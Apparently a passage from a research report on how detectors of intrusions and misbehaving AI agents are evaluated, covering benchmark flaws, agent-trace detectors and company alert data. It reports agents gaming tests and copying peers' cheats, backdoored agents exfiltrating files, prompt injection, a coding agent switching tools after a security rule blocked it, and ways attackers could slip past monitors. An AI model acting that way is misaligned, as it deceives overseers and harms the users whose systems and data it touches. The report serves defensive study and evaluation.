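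The recorders did not always work well. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) found that, in the E3 data, FiveDirections contains the command line for only 3.1 percent of its processes (running programs) and has gaps of up to 8.5 days. Cadets has just 130 distinct commands across nearly 225,000 processes. Guerra and colleagues left OpTC out of their tests, partly because its attacks leave no separate period for tuning a detector before the final test.

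Ordinary activity in the exercises was also simpler than in real use. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of each process's log entries that was new compared with earlier logs. This share was below 20 percent for more than 96 percent of processes in E3, but for only about 65 percent on a real computer, where about a fifth of processes produced only new entries. These public recordings all predate AI agents, so none of them contains agent activity.

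### High accuracy without detection

Audit-LLM, a 2024 system, uses several language-model agents to look for insider threats in logs. One agent divides the investigation into smaller tasks, another builds tools for them, and others reach a verdict and debate it. Its accuracy is 0.961 on CERT r4.2, 0.959 on CERT r5.2 and 0.931 on PicoDomain, a three-day recording of a staged attack on a small simulated network. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, including those on harmless activity.

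An accuracy of 0.961 means little without the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of harmful cases. CERT r4.2 contains about 32.8 million events, of which 7,323 are harmful. A detector that never raises an alert would be correct on 99.98 percent of these events. If it judged employees instead of events, it would be correct for 930 of 1,000, or 93 percent. On a sample in which half the cases were harmful, it would score 50 percent. An accuracy of 0.961 could therefore be worse than never alerting, slightly better or much better, depending on what the system judged.

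A smaller example from Guerra and colleagues shows that accuracy can barely rise even when a detector finds real attacks. One of their test sets, ATLASv2-h2, comes from a Windows computer under staged attack, and 30 of its 7,413 test processes belong to the attacks. A detector that never alerts would be 99.60 percent accurate. Their results for a simple detector work out to 12 of the 30 attack processes found and 10 false alarms, which gives an accuracy of 99.62 percent.

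Many researchers instead report the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate and ignores harmless events that the detector correctly leaves alone:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The detector that never alerts has an F1 of zero, and the simple detector has an F1 of 0.46. F1 still depends on the share of harmful events, because precision does.

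### Log datasets that a simple count can solve

Much research on log anomalies uses two datasets, HDFS and BGL. HDFS comes from a system that stores files across many machines, and BGL comes from a supercomputer. Their labelled anomalies are faults rather than attacks, so even a perfect score would be only indirect evidence of how well a detector catches attacks.

In *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets Used for Evaluation*, Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023) examined six public datasets, including these two. Researchers had used such data to test deep-learning models that look for unusual sequences of events. Landauer and colleagues found that most of the anomalies had little to do with the order of events, and that simple methods detected most of them.

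The code repository *anomaly detection log datasets* contains the detailed results. HDFS has 575,061 sequences of events, each concerning one block of stored data, and 16,838 of them are anomalous. One simple method counts how often each type of event occurs in a sequence, ignoring the order, and flags the sequence if the counts differ too much from those in the training data. After training on about 1 percent of the normal sequences, it found 16,646 anomalies and raised 1,283 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.958.

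For BGL, an even simpler method flagged every event whose type did not occur in a training sample of about 44,000 normal events. It found 348,532 of 348,698 anomalous events and raised 4,912 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.993. On HDFS, the same idea missed 64 percent of the anomalous sequences but still had an accuracy of 98.1 percent.

Repetition in the data is one reason for such high scores. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that HDFS contains only 589 distinct sets of event counts and that 99.96 percent of its sequences have the same counts as at least one other. If researchers split the data at random, nearly every test sequence is likely to have a match in the training data, so a detector can do well by memorising. A random split also lets the detector learn from events that happened after the ones it has to classify. The BGL result has this flaw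 too, because the training sample came from the entire recording and could include types of normal event that first appeared late. A fairer test would train on the earlier part of the recording and test on the later part.

A smaller problem with the labels is that 316 anomalous sequences in HDFS have exactly the same event counts as sequences labelled normal, so no method that only counts events can classify all of them correctly. The datasets also exist in several versions. Two versions of BGL have some different labels, one version of HDFS appears to lack some lines, and another has no timestamps. Two papers that report results on HDFS may therefore have used different data.

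### Graph-based detectors and a list of program names

Papers on detectors that learn normal behaviour from provenance graphs have reported near-perfect accuracy, but companies remain reluctant to use these detectors, according to the *ORTHRUS* paper, which presents one of them. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (2025), Bilot, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt eight leading systems in one framework to test them under the same conditions. They identified nine shortcomings and concluded that the systems were not viable in practice. A simple neural network matched or beat the best of them on five of seven DARPA datasets, and was lighter and faster.

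Guerra and colleagues describe some of the flaws that Bilot and colleagues found. Some systems set their alert threshold using scores from the test period, which a company would not have when installing the detector. Others divided the test scores into groups and treated the highest group as attacks. This assumes an attack is present, but on most days a company has none. Results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting values, so a paper that reported a single run might have reported a lucky one. In *PIDSMAKER* (2026), Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier add that earlier papers prepared, split and labelled the data in incompatible ways.

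Guerra and colleagues then ran their own comparison on four E3 datasets. They used the same labels for every system, kept the final period for testing and trained each learned system five times. They set each threshold at the highest score that any harmless process received in a separate validation period. They excluded known recording errors from the scoring, as well as processes that the attacker might have influenced but that had no clear role in the attack.

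The comparison method listed every program name and path in the training data and flagged any process not on the list. It had the highest F1 on all four datasets.

| Dataset | F1 of the list | Highest F1 of a learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.008 |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0.251 |

The list had the highest score, but an F1 of 0.021 is useless for finding most of an attack. F1 in this test depends on how many of the attack processes a system finds, though, and one correct alert may be enough to start an investigation. On Cadets, 88 percent of the processes flagged by Velox, the simple neural network from the earlier study, were part of an attack, but it found less than 1 percent of all attack processes. An analyst could trust its few alerts but would have to reconstruct almost the whole attack by other means.

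The AUROC was again a poor guide to usefulness. The Magic system had an AUROC of 0.997 on Trace, but its average precision was only 0.006. Average precision measures how concentrated attacks are at the top of the ranking, where analysts look first. When attacks are extremely rare, nearly all of them can rank far down the list even if only a few harmless processes in every thousand score higher.

Theia was the only dataset on which a complex model showed a clear advantage. It records program names, paths and commands for almost all processes, which gives a model more to learn from. Theseus, a model that Guerra and colleagues built for the study, had an average precision of 0.551, while the next best system had 0.088. Theseus also raised fewer false alarms than the list, flagging about one harmless process in every 10,000 compared with 24 for the list. Lowering the threshold to 60 percent of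 its original value increased Theseus's F1 from 0.251 to 0.623, well above the list's 0.273. However, the researchers found this setting by trying several on the test data, so the model could achieve that score, but a company could not have expected it in advance.

### Five detectors on data from real customers

Xiao and colleagues tested five graph-based detectors on customer data from two commercial security services, which cover about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux cloud users. They kept each detector's original settings, including its alert threshold.

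One test used a real attack that had spread to more than 2,000 cloud servers and mined cryptocurrency on them. Five detectors trained on four days of logs from one affected server and were tested on the first day of the attack. Four had an AUROC below 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The fifth, Nodlink, reached 0.92 and found 86 percent of the malicious processes. The attackers had encoded their commands to hide their meaning, but hardly any normal program on the server did this, so the encoded commands stood out to Nodlink, which reads command lines.

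Nodlink also raised nearly 40,000 false alarms. Its precision was about 41 percent when each process is counted separately, but many of these processes were repeated runs of the same program. Grouped by program, its alerts covered 112 malicious programs and 321 harmless ones. This lowers precision to 26 percent, but an analyst then has 433 items to check instead of 67,000.

In another case, an attacker was already stealing information from a computer when the security software was installed, so the training data contained the attack. Nodlink still found 95 percent of the malicious processes, because they were still rare compared with normal activity. The other four detectors had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.54. So an intrusion during the training period can make later detection harder but not impossible.

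To measure false alarms, Xiao and colleagues chose a computer on which new programs, commands and network addresses appeared every day. They trained the five detectors on one day of activity and tested them on the following week. Three flagged more than 23 percent of harmless items. For two of the detectors, Magic and Flash, about half of the false alarms were for activities that appeared only rarely in the training data. For example, one Windows program ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect information about the hardware.

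The researchers then grouped similar processes and treated frequent ones as false alarms, which reduced Nodlink's false-alarm rate from about 25 to about 10 percent. The same change might also hide an attack that repeats the same step many times, as the cryptocurrency miners did, and a test that measures only false alarms cannot show how often that would happen.

These tests are more realistic than the DARPA exercises, but they cover only a few computers and two real attacks. Xiao and colleagues found candidate attacks by running detection rules over the customers' data and investigating the alerts. The test therefore excludes attacks that matched none of the rules, although catching such attacks is the main reason to use anomaly detection.

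### Language models and 75 login scenarios

Language models can read a description of events without first learning a baseline from the company's logs. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) compared three of them with two existing tools. They staged activity on a small laboratory network, where one machine attacked a monitored Linux computer. The logs were real output from that computer and recorded successful logins, failed logins and attempts to use accounts that did not exist.

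They condensed hundreds of events into 75 written scenarios and rated the severity of each from 0 to 5 before running the comparison. They counted the 24 scenarios with a severity of 0 or 1 as normal and the other 51 as anomalous. Twenty of the anomalous scenarios were borderline cases with a severity of 2, such as several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address. The existing tools were Wazuh, which applies rules, and the anomaly detector in OpenSearch, which looks for statistical changes.

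| Method | Anomalies found (of 51) | Missed | False alarms (of 24) | Borderline cases found (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 16 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16 | 35 | 0 | 5 |
| Wazuh | 16 | 35 | 1 | 4 |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 38 | 0 | 3 |

Llama found almost three times as many anomalies as Wazuh with only one more false alarm. GPT-OSS failed because only 22 of its 75 answers followed the required format, though 21 of those were correct. Two repeat runs produced 29 valid answers each. GPT-OSS normally writes out its reasoning before answering, so the limit of 300 tokens per answer may have cut many answers short, but the study did not test this. All three models are small and far behind the best models of 2026, so the results give little indication of the highest performance now possible.

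The test conditions favoured the language models. They received short descriptions in which a researcher had already linked the relevant events, while Wazuh and OpenSearch worked from the log data. The prompt also listed seven signs of suspicious behaviour, such as repeated sequences and unnaturally regular timing, similar to those the researchers had used to label the scenarios. The study supports using a language model to judge events that other software has already linked, but it does not show that the model could find the same attacks in raw logs.

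The mix of cases also affects the scores. Because 68 percent of the scenarios were anomalous, a detector that raised an alert on every scenario would be 68 percent accurate, compared with 52 percent for Wazuh. That detector's F1 would be 0.81, slightly higher than Qwen's.

Llama raised false alarms in two of 24 normal scenarios, or 8.3 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 27 percent. If the rate were 8.3 percent and one in 1,000 scenarios at a company were anomalous, only about 1 percent of Llama's alerts would point to real anomalies.

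### From a recording to a live organisation

Replaying a recording is a good way to compare detectors, because they are all tested on the same attacks and ordinary activity. But the comparison holds only for the chosen threshold and measure. On Theia, the list of program names had a higher F1 score than Theseus at the original threshold, but Theseus had the higher score at a lower threshold.

The precision measured in such a test does not apply to a company where attacks are rarer. On ATLASv2-h2, 12 of the list's 22 alerts were real, a precision of 55 percent. If attack processes were a tenth as common and both error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 11 percent. The false-alarm rate would probably change too, since a company's staff may install new programs more often than the people in the recording did. A company could measure its own false alarms by running the detector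 on its own logs for a few weeks, but it would still have to estimate how often it is attacked.

The attackers in a recording also cannot respond to the detector. If a company used the list of program names, an intruder could give malware the name and location of a familiar program, or work only with tools that the company already uses. The cryptocurrency miners did something similar by changing a server's settings so that their malware ran under the name of a legitimate database program. Guerra and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers, and they warn that on flawed datasets such attacks may exploit weaknesses in the data instead of the detector. A realistic test would require a live system, where attackers could see which actions raised alerts and try again.

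## Tests on recorded activity of AI agents

Recordings of AI agents are easier to get than recordings of break-ins, because a researcher can run an agent thousands of times in a laboratory and keep every trace. But the researcher also decides what counts as a bad run and which tasks count as normal, and both choices can make detection easier than it would be at a company.

### Measured signals and judgement by a language model

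There are two kinds of detectors for bad agent runs. The first measures features of each trace, such as the order of the tool calls, the time between them, how often a call repeats and how much data passes through, and compares them with those of past runs. The second uses a language model to judge whether the agent behaved properly, given the trace and either the task or a set of rules.

When the insurance company's complaint agent emails one customer's file to another customer, the measurements may all be normal, but a language model that reads the complaint and the email could detect the mismatch. If a fault makes the agent query the same table 300 times, a simple count reveals it with very little computation. The language model needs no baseline, so it can start on an agent's first day, but it usually needs message contents that many companies do not store.

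The survey by Wang and colleagues lists nine studies of anomaly detection on agent traces. Three rely on measured signals, and the other six use a language model to interpret at least part of the trace. According to the survey, four of the nine methods can work while the agent is still running. One of these checks each proposed tool call against the user's request and the conversation so far. Methods that need a finished trace can help an investigator, but they run too late to stop an action such as sending an email.

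### How TraceAegis builds a profile

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that combines the two families. It uses only the inputs, outputs and order of calls recorded by a tool gateway, not the agent's prompts or reasoning, so a company could use it on an agent whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret.

The main example is an agent that tells patients which hospital department to visit. The agent fetches a list of symptom keywords, sends the patient's symptoms to a tool that recommends departments, and then gets a checklist from each recommended department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may fetch the two checklists in either order. A detector that had seen only one order might flag the other as an anomaly.

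TraceAegis avoids this by sorting the tools into levels. It gives each tool a level based on the earliest position where it appears in any past run, then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the runs. The keyword tool ends up on the first level, the recommendation tool on the second and the departments on the third. Tools on the same level can appear in any order. TraceAegis then splits every past run into short units that go down through the levels. The ankle patient's run becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one ending in psychiatry.

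Next, a language model turns the units into rules. From a run in which knee pain led to an orthopaedics visit, it extracts a condition (knee pain) and a behaviour (the visit). It then merges the rules from similar runs, so the final rule might allow an orthopaedics visit for knee or arm pain.

TraceAegis checks each new run in two steps. It first splits the run into units and flags it if any unit has never occurred before, for example because the agent contacted a department before it looked up the symptoms. If every unit is familiar, a language model checks whether the run meets the conditions in the matching rules. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist passes the first check and fails the second.

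The second check is deliberately lenient. The published instructions require the model to accept a set of conditions if at least one item resembles an item in the rule, and to ignore extra items. This prevents false alarms when patients describe the same problem differently, but an attacker might get a bad run accepted by including one symptom that resembles one in the rule.

### TraceAegis in tests

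Liu and colleagues tested the detector on the hospital agent and on an agent that routes purchase requests at a car manufacturer. For each agent they collected 1,300 harmless runs and 300 bad ones. In half of the bad runs, the agent made an unfamiliar sequence of calls because the user gave it a task outside its purpose or a tool's response contained malicious instructions. In the other half, the sequence was familiar but the logic was wrong, as when the hospital agent sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The published scores imply that the test included 300 of the harmless runs, so the other 1,000 were presumably used to build the profile.

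The table shows how the two language models that did best with TraceAegis on the hospital agent performed with and without it. The false alarm counts are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

| Agent and language model | Bad runs found alone (of 300) | Bad runs found with TraceAegis | False alarms alone (of 300) | False alarms with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, GPT-OSS 120B | 233 | 291 | 6 | 23 |
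| Hospital, DeepSeek-V3 | 233 | 289 | 15 | 10 |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS 120B | 147 | 280 | 7 | 18 |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 227 | 280 | 12 | 21 |

The profile helped most with purchasing runs in which the sequence was familiar but the logic was wrong. GPT-OSS alone found 13 of these 150 runs, and with TraceAegis it found 130. But false alarms rose in three of the four comparisons. Across the four, TraceAegis flagged between 3 and 8 percent of harmless runs, which would mean 33 to 77 false alarms a day for an agent that handled 1,000 harmless requests daily. The language model also matters a lot. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, TraceAegis flagged about 36 percent of the hospital agent's harmless runs.

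Both agents follow a fixed workflow, so the harmless runs involve different symptoms or purchases but almost the same kind of task. The test also introduced no new tools. TraceAegis would flag every visit to a newly opened department until the company updated the profile, and a coding agent that combines its tools freely would probably produce unfamiliar units continually.

The bad runs may also have been easy to recognise by their length. In the hospital data, harmless runs averaged 4.7 tool calls, while bad runs averaged 3.4 if their sequence was unfamiliar and 6.6 if the sequence was familiar but the logic was wrong. Counting the calls might have caught some of the bad runs, but Liu and colleagues compared TraceAegis only with language models.

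The TraceAegis paper also reports a test at a technology company, on an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. Testers tampered with the agent's workflow, in one case by hiding instructions in a configuration file so that the agent wrote its report before it finished checking. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 tampered sequences, or 94 percent. This is better evidence than the tests on the two laboratory agents because this agent was in real use, but the paper reports no false-alarm rate for it.

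### Failures that a simple count can find

Planted attacks can be more obvious than real ones, so testing detectors on failures that arise by themselves is useful. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, using two systems in which several agents work together. A silent failure is a run that goes wrong without a clear error signal, for example because the agent chooses an irrelevant tool or keeps repeating the same steps.

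The first system answers questions about the stock market. The researchers combined 525 user prompts with three sets of standing instructions, from vague to strict, and three language models, for a total of 4,725 runs. (The paper gives the total as 4,275, but its counts of normal and anomalous runs add up to 4,725.) The second system does research and writing, and produced 894 runs. XGBoost, a method that learns from labelled examples of normal and anomalous runs, was 98 percent accurate on the first system and 95 percent on the second. SVDD, which learns only from normal runs, was 96 and 90 percent accurate.

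However, the definition of an anomaly made these scores easier to achieve. Pathak and colleagues labelled a run anomalous if it contained an error, left the path that an expert expected, or used any agent or tool more than once. Both detectors relied most on the numbers of tools, agents and steps, so they partly relearned the labelling rule. Under this rule, a run would be anomalous even if an agent sensibly repeated a failed search, and more than 60 percent of the runs in each system were labelled anomalous.

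Accuracy also doesn't show how often a detector flags normal runs. The published scores imply that SVDD flagged 9 of 271 normal test runs on the first system, about 3 percent, but 12 of 49 on the second, about 24 percent. The failures that both detectors missed tended to be short runs that took a wrong path without errors or repetition, which are also the hardest for a person to notice. Pathak and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same system, so the results don't show how well it would work on a new system.

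*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* compares detectors with simple counts, mainly on 660 runs by customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Ranking the runs by their number of steps gave an AUROC of 0.72. A detector of repeated loops reached 0.67, and one that looks for rare connections in a graph of the run reached 0.62. Both detectors are reconstructions of published ideas, so the original systems might do better. But the result resembles the one for program names in the previous section, where a plain list beat most of the complex models.

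The language model that judged the same runs did even worse. It called 99 percent of them failures, and ranking them by its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.43, slightly worse than chance. A run's success depended on the final state of a database, and successful and failed conversations could end with the same polite handover to a human. The best detector measured how far the agent model's internal activity was from its activity in successful runs, and reached an AUROC of 0.79. A company can use this method only if it has access to the model's internal activity, which vendors of hosted models rarely provide.

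Failed runs had more steps than successful ones in the airline data but slightly fewer in the shop data. A company using step counts to detect failures would have to learn separately for each agent whether longer or shorter runs suggest failure.

### A detector that fails on other models

Agents that do the same job may run on different language models. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, tested how this affects a detector of backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger activates. The dataset has 1,198 traces from agents running on six models, and half of the traces contain a backdoor.

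Sanna created the bad runs in two ways. Malicious examples in the agent's instructions taught it to collect files whenever a request contained words such as "confidential", and altered tools secretly sent the data they handled to a simulated outside address. The normal runs are more varied than those in the TraceAegis test, covering 100 tasks in web research, data analysis, programming and planning. The software calculated 51 measurements for each run, including delays between steps, repeated sequences and the size of inputs and outputs.

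A detector trained on one model's runs correctly classified 92.7 percent of new runs by the same model, but only 49.2 percent of runs by the other five, which is no better than guessing because half of the runs contained a backdoor. Timing measurements differed most between models. The models ran on different servers, as Sanna acknowledges, so server speed may explain some of the difference. If so, moving an agent to another cloud provider could make a detector less accurate even if the model stayed the same.

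Training on runs from all six models raised the accuracy to 89.8 percent, and adding the model's identity as an input raised it to 90.6 percent. Most of the improvement came from having examples of every model. But this required about 100 runs with a backdoor for each model, and a company would have to create those runs itself. Sanna also did not test the combined detector on a seventh model.

The bad runs also stood out fairly clearly. In the attack that used malicious examples, agents read about 12 files per run, compared with 2 in a normal run. Sanna warns that an attacker who knew the measurements could keep a backdoor within normal limits, but did not test such an attack.

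Even with these advantages, the detector would produce many false alarms. Sanna considers a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 100 contain a backdoor. The combined detector would find 93 of them and raise about 703 false alarms, so about 12 percent of its alerts would be real. The survey counts this method among the four that can work during a run, and the calculation takes less than a millisecond. But Sanna tested it on complete traces, and some of the measurements, such as the total duration, are final only when the run ends.

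### Signals and a judge on the same runs

In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) provide the best direct comparison of the two families. They built detectors for seven applications in which several agents cooperate on a task, such as planning a trip or writing a social media post, and simulated more than 2,000 harmless runs of each application.

Their detectors are autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress normal runs and reconstruct them. They reconstruct a new run poorly if it is unlike the normal ones, and the size of the error is the anomaly score. One detector uses measurements such as duration and the number of tokens. A second uses numerical representations of what the agents wrote, and a third combines the first two. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the input and output of each agent.

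The table shows the share of bad runs each method found and the share of harmless runs it flagged, in five kinds of test. The first two used applications designed to provoke invented facts and biased answers. In the other three, the researchers planted the problem.

| Problem | Combined detector: found | Combined detector: false alarms | GPT-4o: found | GPT-4o: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
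| Invented facts | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Malicious text in the user's request | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Malicious text on a website | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| False information in a database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

The judge was much better at recognising bias and false information, which affect the content of a run but may not change how long it takes or how many tools it uses. The combined detector was better at invented facts and at malicious websites, where GPT-4o flagged almost every harmless run. But the website was designed to make the agents follow one link after another, which made these runs unusual. A prompt injection like the one in the insurance company's complaint, which needs only one extra file and one email, would change a run much less.

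Averaged over all seven applications, the combined detector found 77 percent of bad runs and flagged 27 percent of harmless ones, which is far too many for a busy company. It took about 0.06 seconds per run, while the GPT-4o judge took more than 8. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its scores are little evidence of how well current models would judge the same traces.

The two families can work in sequence. Solomon and colleagues passed the runs that their detectors flagged to a language model, which could declare them harmless. This cut the false-alarm rate by about 60 percent on average. But the model often mistook attacks for cases where an agent had simply invented facts, so an analyst who relied on its explanation might look for a fault instead of an attacker.

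Solomon and colleagues set each alert threshold using known bad runs from the same application, which a company that has never recorded an attack on its agent could not do. They also found that rewording a task without changing its meaning had little effect on the detector, but replacing a tool required retraining. Retraining takes less than five minutes on a graphics processor, but collecting enough harmless runs with the new tool would take much longer, and the company would have weaker protection in the meantime.

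### Cheating that spreads between agents

A detector that compares an agent with other agents assumes that most of them behave properly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how easily one agent's misconduct spreads to others. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

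Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each piece. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also planted one cheat in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. When honest agents posted warnings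 about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12 percent.

These experiments are strong evidence that the shared record caused the cheating, because Vaid changed one feature at a time and fixed the analysis in advance. They are weaker evidence of how often agents cheat this way at companies. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Most experiments also used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models in the study also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The cheating didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

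Some agents also cheated without a planted example. In the first teams, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

Vaid did not test anomaly detection, but the results suggest that comparing agents with their peers works less well as more of the group changes. Suppose a log shows which agents cheated by tailoring their code to a test, and the software scores each agent by surprisal, which is higher for behaviour that is rarer in the group. One cheat among 256 agents scores 8 bits. The score drops to 3.2 bits when 11 percent of the group cheats, and to 1.7 at 30 percent. When 94 percent cheat, cheating scores 0.1 bits and honest work scores 4.1, so the software would flag the honest agents.

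Comparing the whole group with its own past would still reveal the change, as long as the baseline came from before the cheating began. The company would also have to measure something other than the number of passed tests, which would rise because cheating makes failing tests pass. Searching for copied code might not help either, because every cheating agent in Vaid's first experiment wrote its own version of the cheat.

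Vaid identified the cheats with a program written for this purpose, and language models then read the flagged code. The models confirmed 78 percent of the flags in the first experiment and, after Vaid revised the program, at least 99 percent in the next six. But Vaid knew that every problem contained a faulty test, which a company usually would not know.

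## Measurements from companies where AI agents are in use

Security companies can study far more activity on their customers' systems than researchers can record in a laboratory, but they must work out afterwards what each alert meant. In 2026, two of them published counts of alerts connected with AI tools. Most of these alerts came from rules, not from baselines of individual accounts. A rule also depends on an assumption about what is normal, because it is useful only if harmless software rarely does what it describes.

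### Coding agents that trip old rules

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days of activity on customers' Windows computers in June 2026. For each rule that blocks an action, Sophos counted the machines on which an AI agent, or a program the agent had started, triggered it. A machine that triggers the same rule a thousand times counts once, so the figures show how widespread each problem is, not how many alerts it causes. Credential access made up 56.2 percent of the total and execution 28.8 percent. Sophos does not give the number of machines or say how many others ran agents without triggering any of these rules.

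The most common credential rule fires when a program decrypts passwords or other credentials stored by a browser. GStack, a popular add-on for coding agents, does this when an agent needs to control a browser. Sophos considers the case it examined almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule should have fired. In another case, Claude Code closed the user's browser, ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the entries in the Windows password store.

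To install Python, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download the genuine installer from python.org with certutil, a Windows tool for managing certificates that can also fetch files. A rule blocked the download. Codex tried several variations over the next ten minutes, then switched to bitsadmin, another built-in Windows tool, and a second rule blocked that.

Attackers like these tools because they are already on every Windows machine and look legitimate. Switching between them after a command failed used to be a further clue that an intruder was at the keyboard, because a simple malicious script would only stop or repeat the command. Coding agents now routinely switch tools when a command fails, so the behaviour is weaker evidence of an intruder than it was, even if intruders do it as often as ever.

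Sophos also found Cursor, another coding agent, writing a script into the folder of programs that Windows runs at startup. The file name suggested an ordinary application, but Sophos did not have the file's contents, so it could not confirm the script's purpose.

### A tunnel with two explanations

More evidence does not always settle the matter. Elastic reconstructed a session from 23 July 2026 in which Claude Code, running with a setting that reduces requests for approval, started a series of commands on a developer's Mac. One script kept trying a login page at a public web address until the page responded, then sent a username and password and downloaded spending figures. The address belonged to a tunnel service, which lets people on the internet reach a program on a laptop without a firewall change. Other commands in the session opened a second tunnel and installed background jobs to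 keep the connection alive after a restart.

Elastic concluded that the records fit two explanations. An intruder may have been setting up lasting access, or a developer who wanted to reach a private dashboard from elsewhere may have asked the agent to set that up and test it. The script contained the Russian word for "check", which could equally have come from a Russian-speaking attacker or a Russian-speaking developer.

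Several rules fired on parts of the session, but none covered the whole sequence. Elastic advises analysts to put the parts together and not to close such alerts just because a trusted agent started the commands. The developer's request to the agent would be better evidence than another record of the laptop's activity.

### Precision in 73,000 alerts

A much larger count comes from Intezer, which sells automated alert triage. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reports that about 73,000 of about 16.9 million alerts (0.43 percent) were related to AI. The numbers in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

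| Group | Share | Alerts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | 68,700 | The installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop app set off a ransomware alert |
| Unsafe use | 5.8% | 4,200 | An AI code editor opened a tunnel from a computer to the public internet |
| Real attacks | 0.02% | 15 | A phishing email posed as an invitation to Google's "Gemini Ads" |

Precision was 0.02 percent, or about one alert in 5,000, when only real attacks counted as harmful. Counting unsafe use as well raised it to 5.8 percent, or about one in 17. Precision was zero for detecting agents that attackers had taken over. Fishbein found no attack carried out by a customer's own agent, and the real attacks were phishing emails that used well-known AI brands as bait.

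Severity ratings were little help. Fifty-five percent of the "critical" verdicts came from one detection at one customer, where a coding agent was using a standard Windows program to set up its working environment.

Intezer's software closed 81.7 percent of the AI-related alerts automatically, escalated 5.4 percent (about 3,900) to an analyst, and flagged the rest for follow-up. Even if all 15 attacks were among the escalated alerts, only about one in 260 of those alerts was an attack.

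The published figures also show that the software and the later review disagreed on some alerts. The software judged 79.8 percent of the alerts benign, so at least 14 percent of all alerts were noise that it had rated suspicious or malicious. It closed slightly more alerts than it judged benign, so it closed at least about 1,400 without a benign verdict. Because attacks and unsafe use together outnumbered the escalated alerts, at least 300 alerts for attacks or unsafe use did not go straight to an analyst.

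### Labels, silence and growth

Both companies have an interest in how readers interpret these numbers. Intezer's product is more attractive if most alerts are noise that software can close, and Sophos presents its data as proof that its rules work as designed. Each company also labelled its own cases. Fishbein does not say how many of the 73,000 alerts a person checked. If one in 1,000 of the "noise" alerts had really been an attack, the number of attacks would have risen by 69, to over five times the reported total.

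The line between the groups is also unclear. In one case Cursor copied a program's memory with a technique that attackers use to steal passwords, probably while trying to fix a bug. Fishbein describes this in the section on real attacks, although it fits the definition of unsafe use better.

A bigger problem is that the data contain only activity that raised an alert. An agent that sent customer records to an outsider without triggering an alert would not appear in them. The 15 known attacks could be all the attacks that occurred or a small fraction of them, so the detection rate is unknown. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because nobody reports how many harmless actions the agents took. Pasting documents into AI tools is one way data leaves a company, but Fishbein acknowledges that employees who do this rarely set off alerts on their computers.

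Fishbein gives two figures for growth, a rise of 685 percent between February and June 2026 and an 18-fold increase "in six months". The first means that June's figure was 7.85 times February's, or growth of about 67 percent a month, which would produce a 22-fold increase over six months. Both figures can therefore be right if the second covers a longer period. But the second has no dates, and Intezer's reporting was stable across regions only from February to June, so 685 percent is the safer figure. It is still ambiguous, because the article applies it both to the number of alerts and to their share of all alerts. Neither version shows that agents became more dangerous, since customers may have used more of them.

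### What security staff report

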